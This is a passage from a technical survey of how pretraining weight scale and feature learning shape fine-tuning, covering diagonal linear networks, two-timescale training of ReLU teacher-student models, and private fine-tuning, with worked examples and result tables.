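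With a second layer, fine-tuning also changes the part of θ_S outside the span of the fine-tuning inputs. If pretraining began from tiny weights, fine-tuning multiplies that part by the square root of ‖β‖/‖θ_S‖, where β is the final coefficient vector. Suppose the source θ_S is (1, 1), the target θ_T is (4, 4) and the only fine-tuning input is (1, 0). A one-layer model ends at (4, 1), a two-layer model at (4, 1.76), and an infinitely deep linear network at (4, 4). The head grows to fit the larger label, which also scales up the features that fine-tuning left unchanged. As depth increases, the result depends more on the directions of θ_S and θ_T and less on their relative lengths.

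Shachaf and colleagues also found a case in which linear probing fails completely. When a network with one output is pretrained from tiny weights, its backbone ends up responding to only one input direction, θ_S. A new head on that frozen backbone can only rescale the source function, however much target data there is. Kumar and colleagues' result in favour of probing assumed a backbone with k orthonormal rows, which this kind of pretraining cannot produce when k is more than 1. Shachaf and colleagues suggest larger starting weights or several source tasks as remedies.

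### Why later models are diagonal

The effect of feature learning on predictions is hard to study in dense networks with one output, because lazy and rich pretraining produce nearly the same function when the starting weights favour no direction. For example, suppose the only training input is (1, 2), with label 2. Lazy training from large weights finds the shortest coefficient vector that fits, (0.4, 0.8). Rich training from tiny weights also ends at (0.4, 0.8), because everything the network learns lies in the span of the training input. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) identifies this equivalence as a limit of earlier theories. The equivalence breaks down for a structured pretrained backbone, as the distortion results showed.

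In a diagonal linear network, each input coordinate has its own backbone weight w_i and its own head weight v_i, and the function's coefficient for that coordinate is w_i v_i. In practice each coordinate gets two such pairs, and the coefficient is

β_i = w_i⁺v_i⁺ − w_i⁻v_i⁻.

The subtraction lets the function start at zero without the weights being at a saddle point. Large starting weights again lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, (0.4, 0.8), while tiny starting weights lead to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 1). Rich training therefore tends to produce sparse solutions, which use few coordinates.

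The diagonal model is limited because its backbone can strengthen or weaken coordinates but never combine them, so every possible feature exists from the beginning. Anguita and colleagues defend the model on the grounds that the sizes of a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights follow the same equations as a diagonal network. However, the model leaves out changes in the direction of the incoming weights, which also occur in a ReLU network.

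### Two stages and three settings

Anguita and colleagues train a diagonal network to zero error on a source task, keep the backbone, reset the head, and train to zero error on a target task. Three settings control the process:

- The absolute scale c is w² + v² for each coordinate before pretraining.
- The relative scale λ is (w² − v²)/(w² + v²), also before pretraining. It is near 1 if the backbone starts much larger than the head and near −1 if the head starts much larger, which reverses the sign convention of λ-balance in dense networks.
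- The new head has weight γ on every coordinate when fine-tuning begins.

Between the stages they also replace both w_i⁺ and w_i⁻ with their sum. This makes the function zero at the start of fine-tuning, so the network keeps its pretrained features but not its predictions.

Theorem 4.1 gives the function that fine-tuning reaches. The proof first recovers the weights at the end of pretraining. For each coordinate, the balance law keeps w⁺² − v⁺² and w⁻² − v⁻² constant, and w⁺w⁻ + v⁺v⁻ stays constant too. With the pretrained coefficient p_i, these three constants determine all four weights. The quantity that matters for the second stage is

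s_i = (w_i⁺ + w_i⁻)² + γ² = c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (p_i/c)²)) + γ².

The next step follows the coefficients during fine-tuning. Let a be the total of the residuals over the whole of training. The flow equations then give

β_i = s_i sinh(2(Xᵀa)_i).

A coordinate with a large s_i responds strongly to the same training signal. Solving for Xᵀa gives the condition for minimising a penalty subject to fitting the data, so fine-tuning ends at the solution with the smallest total of

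q_i(β_i) = (s_i/2) · [1 − √(1 + (β_i/s_i)²) + (β_i/s_i) arcsinh(β_i/s_i)].

(The formula printed in the paper has half the γ² term that its own proof gives. This only changes the scale on which γ is measured.)

When |β_i| is much smaller than s_i, the penalty is close to β_i²/(4s_i), which spreads the solution over many coordinates. When |β_i| is much larger than s_i, the penalty grows almost in proportion to |β_i|, which favours sparse solutions.

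### Working out the penalty

When c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a coordinate with a pretrained coefficient of 1 has s = 1.01, and one that pretraining did not use has s = 0.02. The penalty for a fine-tuned coefficient of 1 is 0.232 on the used coordinate and 1.813 on the unused one, almost eight times as large.

An example with three coordinates shows how this affects the fit. Pretraining gave the first two a coefficient of 1 and did not use the third. The target is (0, 1, 0), so it needs only one of the two pretrained features. The single training input is (1, 2, 2), with label 2. The costs in the table are for a coefficient of 1, with γ = 0 throughout, and only the ratio of the two costs within a row is meaningful:

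| Settings | Cost if used | Cost if unused | Fitted coefficients | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c = 0.01, λ = 0 | 0.232 | 1.813 | (0.37, 0.80, 0.02) | 0.18 |
| c = 0.01, λ = 0.99 | 0.122 | 1.478 | (0.39, 0.79, 0.02) | 0.19 |
| c = 0.01, λ = −0.99 | 2.149 | 4.105 | (0.07, 0.95, 0.02) | 0.01 |
| c = 1, λ = 0 | 0.102 | 0.123 | (0.24, 0.48, 0.40) | 0.49 |

Training from scratch with c = 0.01 gives (0.05, 0.49, 0.49), with an error of 0.50. The network avoids the first coordinate because the second and third fit the label more easily, but it uses those two equally. Pretraining with λ = 0 rules out the third coordinate but spreads the fit over the first two. With λ = −0.99 the network avoids both the first and third coordinates, and with c = 1 it avoids neither well.

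The first three rows have the same pretrained function, because the solution that pretraining reaches depends on c but not on λ. They differ in how the layers share each coefficient. A head that starts larger ends up with a larger share of the coefficient, so the backbone left after the head is reset is smaller. Fine-tuning then starts from smaller weights and is richer. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions after pretraining, so that no test of the pretrained function distinguishes them, and still learn differently during fine-tuning.

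### Four regimes

Anguita and colleagues classify settings by two measures. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the fine-tuned coefficient grows by 1%. It is 1 for a fully sparse preference and 2 for none. Pretraining dependence is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the pretrained coefficient grows by 1%, and it lies between −1 and 0. The limits are:

| Regime | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence | How to reach it |
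| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: rich, independent of pretraining | 1 | 0 | λ near −1, γ near 0 |
| II: lazy, dependent on pretraining | 2 | −1 | c near 0, λ near 1 |
| III: lazy, independent of pretraining | 2 | 0 | very large c or γ |
| IV: rich, dependent on pretraining | below 2 | below 0 | intermediate λ, small c and γ |

Proposition 5.1 shows that the ℓ-order and the dependence always sum to at least 1, so no setting gives an ℓ-order of 1 together with a dependence of −1. For a used coordinate in the example, λ = 0 gives an ℓ-order of 1.89 and a dependence of −0.88, which is close to regime II, while λ = −0.99 gives 1.23 and −0.23.

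In the example, the fit gave the third coordinate only a fiftieth of the second one's coefficient, even with a dependence of only −0.23. The dependence describes the effect of small changes in a pretrained coefficient, whereas used and unused coordinates differ by a factor of 50 in s. The advantage of used coordinates also fades slowly as λ approaches −1. At λ = −0.9999, an unused coordinate is still penalized 1.4 times as much as a used one. When c is small, λ must therefore be extremely close to −1 to reach regime I, and much of the range near that limit behaves like regime IV.

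Anguita and colleagues use the replica method to predict test errors on random tasks. The pretraining task uses a random 10% of the coordinates. The target task uses some of these, some new ones, or both, with coefficients unrelated in sign or size to the pretrained ones. The replica method, a technique from statistical physics, reduces a very large estimation problem to estimating a single noisy coordinate, whose noise level must be consistent with the average error. The method is not rigorous in general, but its predictions agreed with simulations of networks with 5,000 coordinates.

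Regime II did best when the target used exactly the pretrained coordinates, regime I when it used none of them, and regime IV when it used a small subset. When there was too little source data for perfect pretraining, a negative λ could help even if the tasks used the same coordinates, because it let fine-tuning correct badly learned features.

### Tests on image networks and Transformers

For the main test, Anguita and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 on 49,000 images from 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. They repeated this for fifty random choices of classes (an appendix gives thirty seeds). To imitate a lower λ, they multiplied the starting weights of the first layer and the first three of four residual stages by a factor κ.

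Values of κ below 1 improved accuracy after fine-tuning, but the order among individual values was inconsistent and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Increasing all the starting weights reduced accuracy, and shrinking the last layer before fine-tuning raised it for intermediate numbers of training images. All three results are in the direction the diagonal model predicts for a target that depends on a subset of the pretrained features.

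Several variations left the benefit of a small κ in place:

- fine-tuning on two classes of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where pretraining beat training from scratch only for intermediate numbers of images;
- replacing plain gradient descent with the Adam optimiser, which made the effect slightly smaller;
- pretraining on 60 classes and drawing the fine-tuning task from the other 40.

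Anguita and colleagues also looked for regime IV in the features themselves. If fine-tuning selects among pretrained features, the fine-tuned features should vary along fewer directions than the pretrained ones, and nearly all of those directions should already be present in the pretrained features. They found this pattern in the last stage of the network when they lowered κ, the overall scale or the size of the last layer.

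κ is an imperfect proxy for λ. In a diagonal network whose layers start equal, scaling down the backbone weights lowers c as well as λ, so a benefit from small κ could come from either change. ResNet-18 also contains batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's output and so cancels much of the weight scale's effect on the function the network computes. Smaller weights then mainly make each training step larger relative to the weights. Anguita and colleagues mention optimiser effects and batch normalisation as complications, and did not control how many features the two tasks share.

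The Transformer experiment controls the relation between tasks better. Anguita and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer for one million steps on six tasks, addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194. They then fine-tuned it for 32,000 steps on nine moduli, with 25 seeds per setting: the three from pretraining, three that share prime factors with them (55, 87 and 97) and three that do not (49, 127 and 169). The fine-tuning task is described as modular addition in the text but as multiplication in the figure's caption. Smaller starting weights in the embedding, the layer that turns each number into a vector, generally gave a lower validation error. Moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder, as one would expect if the network reuses features tied to particular factors.

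### Rescaling the weights after pretraining

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, had already derived the penalty for the case where pretraining starts from infinitesimal weights with equal layers. In that case s_i = |p_i| + γ², and the ℓ-order and pretraining dependence sum to exactly 1. They discovered regime IV, which they call nested feature selection, and reached it by multiplying all the weights by a factor below 1 after pretraining.

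In the diagonal model with γ = 0, shrinking the backbone after pretraining has the same effect as choosing a negative λ before pretraining. Multiplying the backbone by a factor r multiplies every s_i by r², and a relative scale of λ multiplies it by 1 + λ. Choosing λ = −0.99 is therefore equivalent to shrinking a balanced backbone to a tenth of its size after pretraining. Someone who downloads a pretrained model can shrink its backbone but cannot choose λ.

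Lippl and Lindsey also compared fine-tuning with training on both tasks at once. Joint training with small weights minimises the sum of 2√(p_i² + β_i²) over coordinates. If p_i = 1, adding a target coefficient of 1 raises this sum by 0.83, compared with 2 on a coordinate that the other task does not use. The ratio is 2.4, much smaller than the 7.8 for fine-tuning in the first row of the table. Joint training therefore favours reuse less than fine-tuning does, and it also selects among shared features only in a narrow range.

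In ReLU networks, features can also change direction. Lippl and Lindsey could not derive what gradient descent does in these networks, so they analysed the solution that fits the target with the smallest total squared change in the weights. The penalty they derived from this stand-in for gradient descent predicts a stronger preference for sparsity when features change direction. In simulations, networks learned first from a teacher with six hidden units and then from one that used a subset of those units. Fine-tuning took advantage of this overlap without any rescaling, a result they had seen before deriving the penalty. Fine-tuning also beat joint training when the target's features were similar but not identical to the pretrained ones (cosine 0.9). This benefit disappeared when the target's features were much weaker than the pretrained ones.

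On the same 98-to-2 split of CIFAR-100, shrinking the weights of ResNet-18 before fine-tuning improved accuracy. Rescaling the weights of a Vision Transformer in either direction lowered accuracy, and its features already showed signs of nested selection at the normal scale. The best scaling factor therefore depends on the architecture and cannot be derived from the shallow theory. Anguita and colleagues also found that shrinking improved accuracy, but with different factors. They attribute this difference to their different training parameters.

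### Keeping the pretrained predictions

Both of these theories reset the function to zero before fine-tuning, which discards the signs of the pretrained coefficients. The penalty on a coefficient of 1 is then the same as on a coefficient of −1, whatever the pretrained coefficient was. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* instead starts fine-tuning with the pretrained coefficients still in place, as might happen when a model keeps its old head. The paper does not model how pretraining found those coefficients.

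In the limit of equal layers, the penalty is |β_i| for a coordinate that was unused in pretraining. For a coordinate that was used, the penalty is zero if the coefficient keeps its pretrained sign and 2|β_i| if it changes sign. The size of the pretrained coefficient has only a second-order effect.

This leads to a count of how many examples fine-tuning needs. Suppose the target uses s of d coordinates. Let m be the number of these that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, and f the number of coordinates that pretraining used needlessly. With random Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, fine-tuning recovers the target exactly, with high probability, from a number of examples proportional to

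s + f + m log d.

The logarithm arises from searching all d coordinates, and it applies only to the m coordinates that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, the expression is 1,021 without pretraining. It falls to 192 if pretraining found 90 of the 100 coordinates with the right signs, and to 468 if 30 of those 90 signs were wrong.

Noisy labels require early stopping, because a model that fits them exactly also fits the noise. The paper proves that, with enough examples and sufficiently strong coefficients, the training path includes all the true coordinates before it adds a new false one. The proof requires additional examples in proportion to m² + mf, though the paper conjectures that these are unnecessary. The proof does not guarantee that training removes needless coordinates left from pretraining. The weighted Lasso, an explicit method that applies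 a reduced but nonzero penalty to coordinates used in pretraining, removes the needless ones and is unaffected by wrong signs.

In the three-coordinate example, if fine-tuning starts from the function (1, 1, 0) without a reset, in the limit of equal layers, it ends at (0.78, 0.61, 0), with a squared error of 0.76. Every nonnegative combination of the first two coordinates has no penalty to leading order, so nothing favours the sparse target. With one training example, keeping the pretrained predictions gives a larger error than any row of the table, because the pretrained coefficient of the first coordinate is wrong for the new task.

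### Wide networks that learn features in both stages

Diagonal networks cannot form new combinations of inputs. In *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) returned to dense networks and let the number of features go to infinity, with the weights scaled so that features still change during training. In this limit the neurons become statistically independent, and a two-layer network obeys a closed set of equations even with a nonlinearity. One number sets how rich pretraining is, and another sets how rich the second stage is. They use "fine-tuning" to mean the lazy limit of the second stage, which in their linear calculations is linear probing.

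Let the network be linear, with source and target coefficient vectors of equal length and α the cosine of the angle between them. With unlimited source data, pretraining makes the backbone more sensitive to the source direction by a factor 1 + χ, where χ = √(1 + g²) − 1 and g is the richness. If the number of target examples is a fraction ν of the number of input coordinates, the test loss of linear probing simplifies to

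(1 − ν) · [1 − α² + α²/(1 + χν)²].

The loss with an untrained backbone is 1 − ν, so pretraining helps whenever α is not zero. With ν = 0.5 and χ = 3, pretraining lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.08 if the two functions are identical (α = 1), and to 0.395 if α = 0.5.

Limited source data tilt the strengthened direction towards noise, which in the linear model reduces the benefit of pretraining but does not make it harmful. Lauditi and colleagues conclude that it can be harmful, and their formula for the loss does exceed 1 − ν for some values of its constants. But with their random starting weights, the balance law allows only one strengthened direction, a mixture of source and noise. Under that restriction the formula never exceeds 1 − ν, because strengthening a useless direction does not raise the loss on average when the rest of the backbone stays intact.

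Pretraining does cause harm in the extreme case where it is so rich that the backbone responds to only one direction, as in Shachaf and colleagues' frozen network. With plentiful source data, the loss is then 1 − α² regardless of the number of target examples. If α = 0.8, the loss is 0.36, and training from scratch does better once ν exceeds 0.64.

When the units were ReLUs and both stages were rich, Lauditi and colleagues' equations closely matched networks with 20,000 hidden units. Pretraining on a linear function lowered the test loss when the network then learned the square of that function from 100 examples in 100 dimensions. Pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial did not help the network learn a second-degree one, even though the cosine similarity between their input directions was 0.8. Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the backbone had learned high-degree components that were unnecessary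 for the simpler task. On CIFAR-10, pretraining on 10,000 images from two classes lowered the test loss after fine-tuning on 200 images from two other classes, however rich the fine-tuning was. In a separate test with a frozen backbone, the advantage of richer pretraining shrank as the number of target images grew.

### How the models relate the two tasks

The conditions for successful pretraining differ partly because each model builds in its own notion of related tasks:

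| Model | Relation between the tasks | What the second stage inherits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lampinen and Ganguli | an angle between input directions, with unrelated outputs | nothing, as the tasks train together |
| Shachaf and colleagues | any two linear functions of the same inputs | the whole function |
| Lippl and Lindsey | shared coordinates, or similar features in ReLU networks | the backbone |
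| Anguita and colleagues | shared coordinates, with unrelated signs and sizes | the backbone |
| *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* | shared coordinates, usually with the same signs | the whole function |
| Lauditi and colleagues | an angle between linear functions; any two tasks in the nonlinear equations | a frozen backbone, or all the weights |

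Keeping the pretrained function reduces the number of examples needed for fine-tuning if the coefficients' signs carry over from one task to the next. When they don't, as in Anguita and colleagues' random tasks, the pretrained predictions are no guide to the new coefficients, so resetting the function loses little. For real pairs of tasks, nobody knows in advance which coordinates or signs they share, so the theories explain why a given scale of weights might help but can't yet be used to choose one.

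In all six models, test error is also defined on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the fine-tuning examples. Kumar and colleagues found that feature distortion does harm when test inputs favour directions outside the span of those examples, and none of the six models covers that case. The combined effect of pretraining scale and distribution shift therefore remains unsolved, even in the linear case.

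## Tests on small nonlinear networks

In a real network, nobody knows exactly which features a task needs, so a change in the features could be damage or progress. Small artificial tasks avoid this problem by using one network, the teacher, to generate the labels. A second network, the student, starts with some of the teacher's weights, and researchers can check whether fine-tuning damages them. These studies use ReLU networks, where only some of the linear results still hold.

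### Which linear facts survive a ReLU

A ReLU unit with incoming weights w outputs max(0, wᵀx). For one hidden layer without biases, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, write the gradient flow of unit i as

dw_i/dt = v_i D_i, dv_i/dt = w_iᵀD_i.

D_i is the average, over the training examples, of the residual times the input, where examples on which unit i is inactive count as zero. In a linear network, D is the same for every unit.

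This difference removes most of the balance law. The quantity v_i v_j − w_iᵀw_j stays constant if units i and j are active on the same examples, but otherwise it can drift. Only the diagonal entries, v_i² − ‖w_i‖², stay constant whatever the data. For k features, *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) lists k(k + 1)/2 conserved quantities in a linear network and k in a ReLU network, or 5,050 and 100 when k = 100. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) finds that a two-layer ReLU network without biases has no conserved quantities when trained with momentum, a common addition to gradient descent.

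Kumar and colleagues' proof that fine-tuning distorts features doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because it multiplies the whole balance matrix by the ideal head on both sides.

The proof also relies on inputs orthogonal to the training data keeping their features, which remains true in the smallest ReLU networks. Each w_i moves only within the span of the training inputs, so if u is orthogonal to all of them, w_iᵀu never changes, and neither does max(0, w_iᵀu). But most test inputs lie partly inside the training span and partly outside it, and a ReLU doesn't treat the two parts separately. Suppose a unit has weights (1, −2), the only training input is (1, 0), and training raises the first weight to 3. The unit's output rises from 1 to 3 on (1, 0), stays at 0 on (0, 1), and rises from 0 to 1 on (1, 1). In a linear network, the output on (1, 1) would rise by 2, the same as on (1, 0).

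With a second hidden layer, training on one input changes the features of other inputs, even those exactly orthogonal to it. ReLU outputs are never negative, so orthogonal inputs produce overlapping features. In a wide layer of random ReLU units, the features of two orthogonal inputs have a cosine of about 1/π, or 0.32, so training the next layer on one input changes its response to the other. Biases have the same effect, even in linear networks, because a bias acts like an extra input coordinate that equals 1 for every example.

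### A network with one feature missing

In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion study a student that must keep m features and learn one more. The teacher has m + 1 ReLU units with weights w₁*, …, w_{m+1}*, and its label for an input is the sum of their outputs. The inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors, and the labels have no noise.

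The student also has m + 1 units. The first m start with the teacher's weights, and the last one points in a random direction and has a tiny length α. This setup idealises a pretrained network with some spare capacity. Boursier and Flammarion argue that pretraining tends to leave unused units small, especially with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

Linear probing cannot supply the missing feature, but it partly makes up for it with the old ones. Suppose that the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and that data are unlimited. Each unit then outputs 0.40 on average, so the old units can imitate the average output of the missing one. The correct head weight for each old unit is 1, but a probe on the old units gives each of them

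1 + 1/(m + π − 1),

which is 1.045 for m = 20. Together, these small excesses add 0.36 to the average prediction, nearly the 0.40 that was missing. They arise because the head has no bias. A bias could supply the missing average itself, and the weights would stay at 1.

This probe fits the labels very well. With m = 20, its mean squared error is only 5% of their variance.

### Why the old units stay still

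In two-timescale training, the head learns much faster than the backbone. Boursier and Flammarion analyse the limit in which the head is always optimal for the current backbone and the backbone follows gradient flow.

In this limit, units change direction but not length. A unit's length changes only if the products of its output and the residuals have a nonzero sum over the training set, and the best head makes that sum zero. The balance law for unequal learning rates gives the same result, since a very fast head can grow without the backbone growing. The diagonal networks of Anguita and colleagues cannot capture this kind of learning, because their features can change size but not direction.

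How fast a unit turns depends on its length. A ReLU unit of length α with head weight c/α computes the same function as a unit of length 1 in the same direction with head weight c. The new unit's length α is small, so the best head gives it a large weight, which multiplies its gradient by 1/α. A gradient step of a given size also turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one, which gives another factor of 1/α. The new unit therefore turns at a rate proportional to 1/α². If α is 0.01 and the old units have length 1, this factor is 10,000 times larger for the new unit than for the old ones.

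As α approaches zero, the new unit can finish turning before the old ones have moved noticeably. Once it matches the missing unit and the head has readjusted, the error is zero and the old units stop moving. The old units' head weights start too high and return to 1 only at the end.

Freezing the old units and their head weights would be simpler, and would reduce the task to learning a single ReLU unit. Boursier and Flammarion compare this to LoRA. It works here because the new task uses every old feature with its old weight, which practitioners cannot normally assume.

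### How many examples the new feature needs

The main theorem covers the limit of a tiny new unit and an infinitely fast head, with perpendicular teacher weights of length 1. It requires m to be above some constant, and

d ≥ C m² ln(1/δ) and n ≥ C (d + ln(1/δ)),

where n is the number of fine-tuning examples, δ is the permitted chance of failure and C is an unspecified constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cosine between the new unit and the missing one is then at least 1 − exp(−c(t − Cm)) at every time t ≥ Cm, with c another constant. The student recovers the missing feature exactly in the end, and its test loss goes to zero.

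The number of examples is proportional to d and does not depend on m. Learning all m + 1 units from scratch would need at least on the order of md examples, because about that many weights are unknown. With m = 20 and d = 500, the teacher has 10,500 incoming weights, and only 500 of them are new to the student.

m still matters in two other ways. Training takes longer, because the old units already imitate part of the missing output and leave the new unit little to do at first. If it starts perpendicular to all the teacher's units, the best head gives it only 1/(m + π) of its final weight, or 4% for m = 20, and it turns slowly until that share grows.

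The other effect is the condition that d must grow like m². The loss has bad local minima, so the new unit must start in a direction that overlaps little with the old units. A random direction overlaps with their span by about √(m/d), and the proof requires this overlap to be at most 1/(4(π − 1)√m). For m = 20 the limit is 0.026, which a random direction would meet only in about 29,000 dimensions. The experiment below worked with 500 dimensions, where the overlap is about 0.2, so the proof's condition is probably much stricter than necessary.

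### The experiment

Boursier and Flammarion tested the theory with m = 20, d = 500 and n = 4,000. They relaxed some of the assumptions by giving the teacher a random head and random Gaussian weights, which are neither perpendicular nor equally long. The old units had a length of about 22 and the new one about 0.022. In the two-timescale run, the head's learning rate was 1,000 times the backbone's.

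To measure distortion, they fitted a new linear head on the fine-tuned backbone, using labels from the pretraining teacher (the one with only the first 20 units), and recorded the mean squared error. If a linear head can still recover the old function, the distortion is zero. Unlike the distances and cosines that Ren and colleagues use, this measure is unaffected by any change that a head can undo, such as a stretched unit.

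| Method | Test loss | Distortion of old features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probing | stops falling at a level set by the missing feature | none |
| Full fine-tuning | deteriorates more than with LP-FT | high |
| LP-FT | good at first, then rises | about as high as full fine-tuning |
| Two-timescale training | low, but takes many more epochs | almost none |
| Penalty on backbone movement | low, but takes many more epochs | low |

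Every method except linear probing eventually reached almost zero training loss. A student trained from random weights did too, but its test loss was too high to fit on the chart. Pretraining therefore changed which of the many near-perfect fits the student found, as well as speeding up optimisation.

The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so this damage differs from the kind in Kumar and colleagues' theory. In their linear model, harm appears only along input directions that the training examples don't cover, and 4,000 Gaussian inputs cover all 500 directions. A linear student would have only 500 coefficients, so any perfect fit to the training data would be the correct one. The ReLU student has 10,521 weights and can fit the 4,000 labels in many ways that are wrong on other inputs, so full fine-tuning can lose accuracy even on in-distribution data.

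The distortion is also hard to see in the weights. After 5,000 epochs of full fine-tuning or LP-FT, the old units still closely matched the teacher's, and Boursier and Flammarion report that predictions suffered even at a cosine of 0.997. At that cosine, a unit has turned by 4.4 degrees, and its error is about 0.6% of its mean squared output. If twenty units have equal head weights and independent errors of this size, their combined error is 12% of one unit's mean squared output. A high average cosine is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has preserved the features.

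The penalty in the last row, known as L2-SP, adds the squared distance from the starting weights to the loss. It worked well only when applied to the backbone alone, and penalising the head as well made the results substantially worse. Completely reversing the tiny new unit adds about 0.002 to the squared distance, whereas turning one old unit by 5 degrees adds about 3.8. The penalty therefore holds the old units in place but barely restricts the new one, as long as the head can grow to make use of it. Boursier and Flammarion also warn that such a penalty could interfere with learning on tasks where the old features need small corrections.

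### Why probing first only delays the damage

The result for LP-FT is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' proposition that LP-FT leaves perfect features unchanged. The proposition assumes complete features, which leave no error after probing. In the ReLU task one feature is missing, so some error always remains, and with equal learning rates this error changes the whole backbone.

A calculation for perpendicular teacher weights and unlimited data shows that, if fine-tuning starts from the probed head with m = 20, this error's first push on each old unit points within about 11 degrees of the missing unit's direction. All twenty old units therefore start to turn towards a feature that only the new unit should learn. Under two-timescale training they receive a similar push, but the new unit removes the error before they have turned far.

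In the experiment, the test loss of LP-FT was lowest at epoch 160, before the student had properly learned the new feature. By epoch 5,000, the student had partly learned it, but the damage to the old features outweighed the gain. Stopping early would therefore have kept the test loss low, but the student would not have properly learned the feature that fine-tuning was meant to add.

With perpendicular weights, the probe leaves only 5% of the variance unexplained, so the proposition's assumption nearly holds. Its conclusion can still fail, because a small, persistent error can move the features far over a long training run. This is a more serious problem for LP-FT than the objection that no real probe fits perfectly.

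### Starting from real pretraining

Boursier and Flammarion also replaced the idealised start with actual pretraining. They trained a 100-unit student for a million steps on labels from a 20-unit teacher. They then fine-tuned it with 8,000 examples on a task that used ten of the teacher's 20 features, chosen at random, and one new feature.

Two-timescale training and the penalty again learned the new feature with little distortion, though they needed more data and more epochs than before. Full fine-tuning and LP-FT again distorted the old features, but LP-FT distorted them less. The finding that probing first gives almost no protection therefore depends on the idealised start, while a fast head helps with or without it. The distortion score is harder to interpret here because it covers all 20 pretrained features and the new task needs only ten. Losing a feature the task doesn't need raises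 the score without harming performance on that task.

The ranking of methods can shift between two versions of a toy task, so these experiments cannot predict the size of the effects in a large network. The mechanism may not transfer either, because it relies on a spare unit turning quickly when its weight vector is short and its head weight is large. In a deep network, how fast a unit turns depends on every layer above it, and normalisation layers weaken the link between the length of a unit's weight vector and the size of its output. Large pretrained networks also have no teacher to compare with, so nobody can list the features they lack. Finally, all the test inputs were in-distribution, so the experiments did not test accuracy under distribution shift, the main reason Kumar and colleagues proposed LP-FT.

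### Fine-tuning with privacy noise

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models DP-SGD as gradient flow with continuous noise on every weight.

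With noise of this kind, neither of the facts behind the linear distortion proof holds. The noise moves the backbone in every direction, so features change even for inputs outside the training span. It also shifts the balance matrix, vvᵀ − BBᵀ. If every weight receives independent noise of variance s per unit of time, the average of this matrix falls at the rate (d − 1)s times the identity, because each feature has d incoming weights and only one outgoing weight. Noise in the weights therefore tends to enlarge the backbone relative to the head, whereas the label noise that Zhang and colleagues studied tends to shrink it.

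For two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs, the 2024 version of the paper gives upper bounds on the expected training loss. After long training, the bound for linear probing levels off at γ + kσ², where k is the number of features, σ is the noise level and γ is the lowest loss that any head can reach on the pretrained features. The bound for full fine-tuning levels off at

σ² [(1 + d)‖XᵀY‖ + d] / c, with c = kβ − 1 − √2 σ²(1 + d),

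where β sets the scale of the starting head and c must be positive. Without noise, this second limit is zero, while probing is left with γ. With noise, the limit for full fine-tuning grows with d, because the backbone has d noisy weights for every feature.

When k = 10, d = 100, β = 1, ‖XᵀY‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.001, probing has the smaller upper bound only if γ is below 0.013, which requires nearly perfect pretrained features. With σ² = 0.01 instead, it has the smaller upper bound whenever γ is below 0.165. Comparing upper bounds cannot prove that one method beats another, as the 2024 version acknowledges.

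The published version adds approximate upper and lower bounds for two-layer ReLU networks. Ke and colleagues attribute the distortion to a mismatch between the pretrained backbone and a random head, and prove that probing first can reduce it. This supports Kumar and colleagues' explanation in a nonlinear network. It is also consistent with Boursier and Flammarion's result after real pretraining, where probing first reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

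The theory predicts that full fine-tuning does best with little noise, LP-FT with a moderate amount and linear probing with a lot. The 2024 version tests this on five image architectures. For ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet without privacy and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, the test accuracies (in percent) were:

| Noise level σ | Linear probing | LP-FT (five epochs each) | Full fine-tuning |
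| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 82.4 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 0.3 | 61.1 | 66.1 | 53.3 |
| 0.5 | 61.1 | 60.8 | 40.7 |
| 1.0 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 30.9 |

The best method changed in the predicted order. The other architectures mostly followed the same pattern, though with a small vision transformer, LP-FT slightly outperformed full fine-tuning even without noise.

These accuracies are stronger evidence for the predicted ranking than for distortion as its cause. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and its new head has only about 20,000, so full fine-tuning receives far more noise in total than probing does. That alone could explain much of the drop from 96.8% to 30.9%, whether or not a random head also distorts the features. In the runs without noise, where this explanation doesn't apply, ResNet-50's accuracy fell steadily as probing took up more of the ten epochs.

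## Measurements on image networks

Researchers who study image networks have no teacher network to compare with, so they measure accuracy on ID and OOD images and how far the features move. The linear model has been fairly good at predicting how far features move, but worse at predicting when the movement does harm.

### Ten distribution shifts

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues tested their theory on six image tasks with ten OOD test sets in total. One task, Living-17, is to sort photographs into 17 kinds of animal. Its training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the OOD images show brown bears and polar bears. DomainNet has sketches for training and photographs, paintings and clip art for OOD testing. FMoW has satellite images of North America for training and of Africa and Europe for OOD testing.

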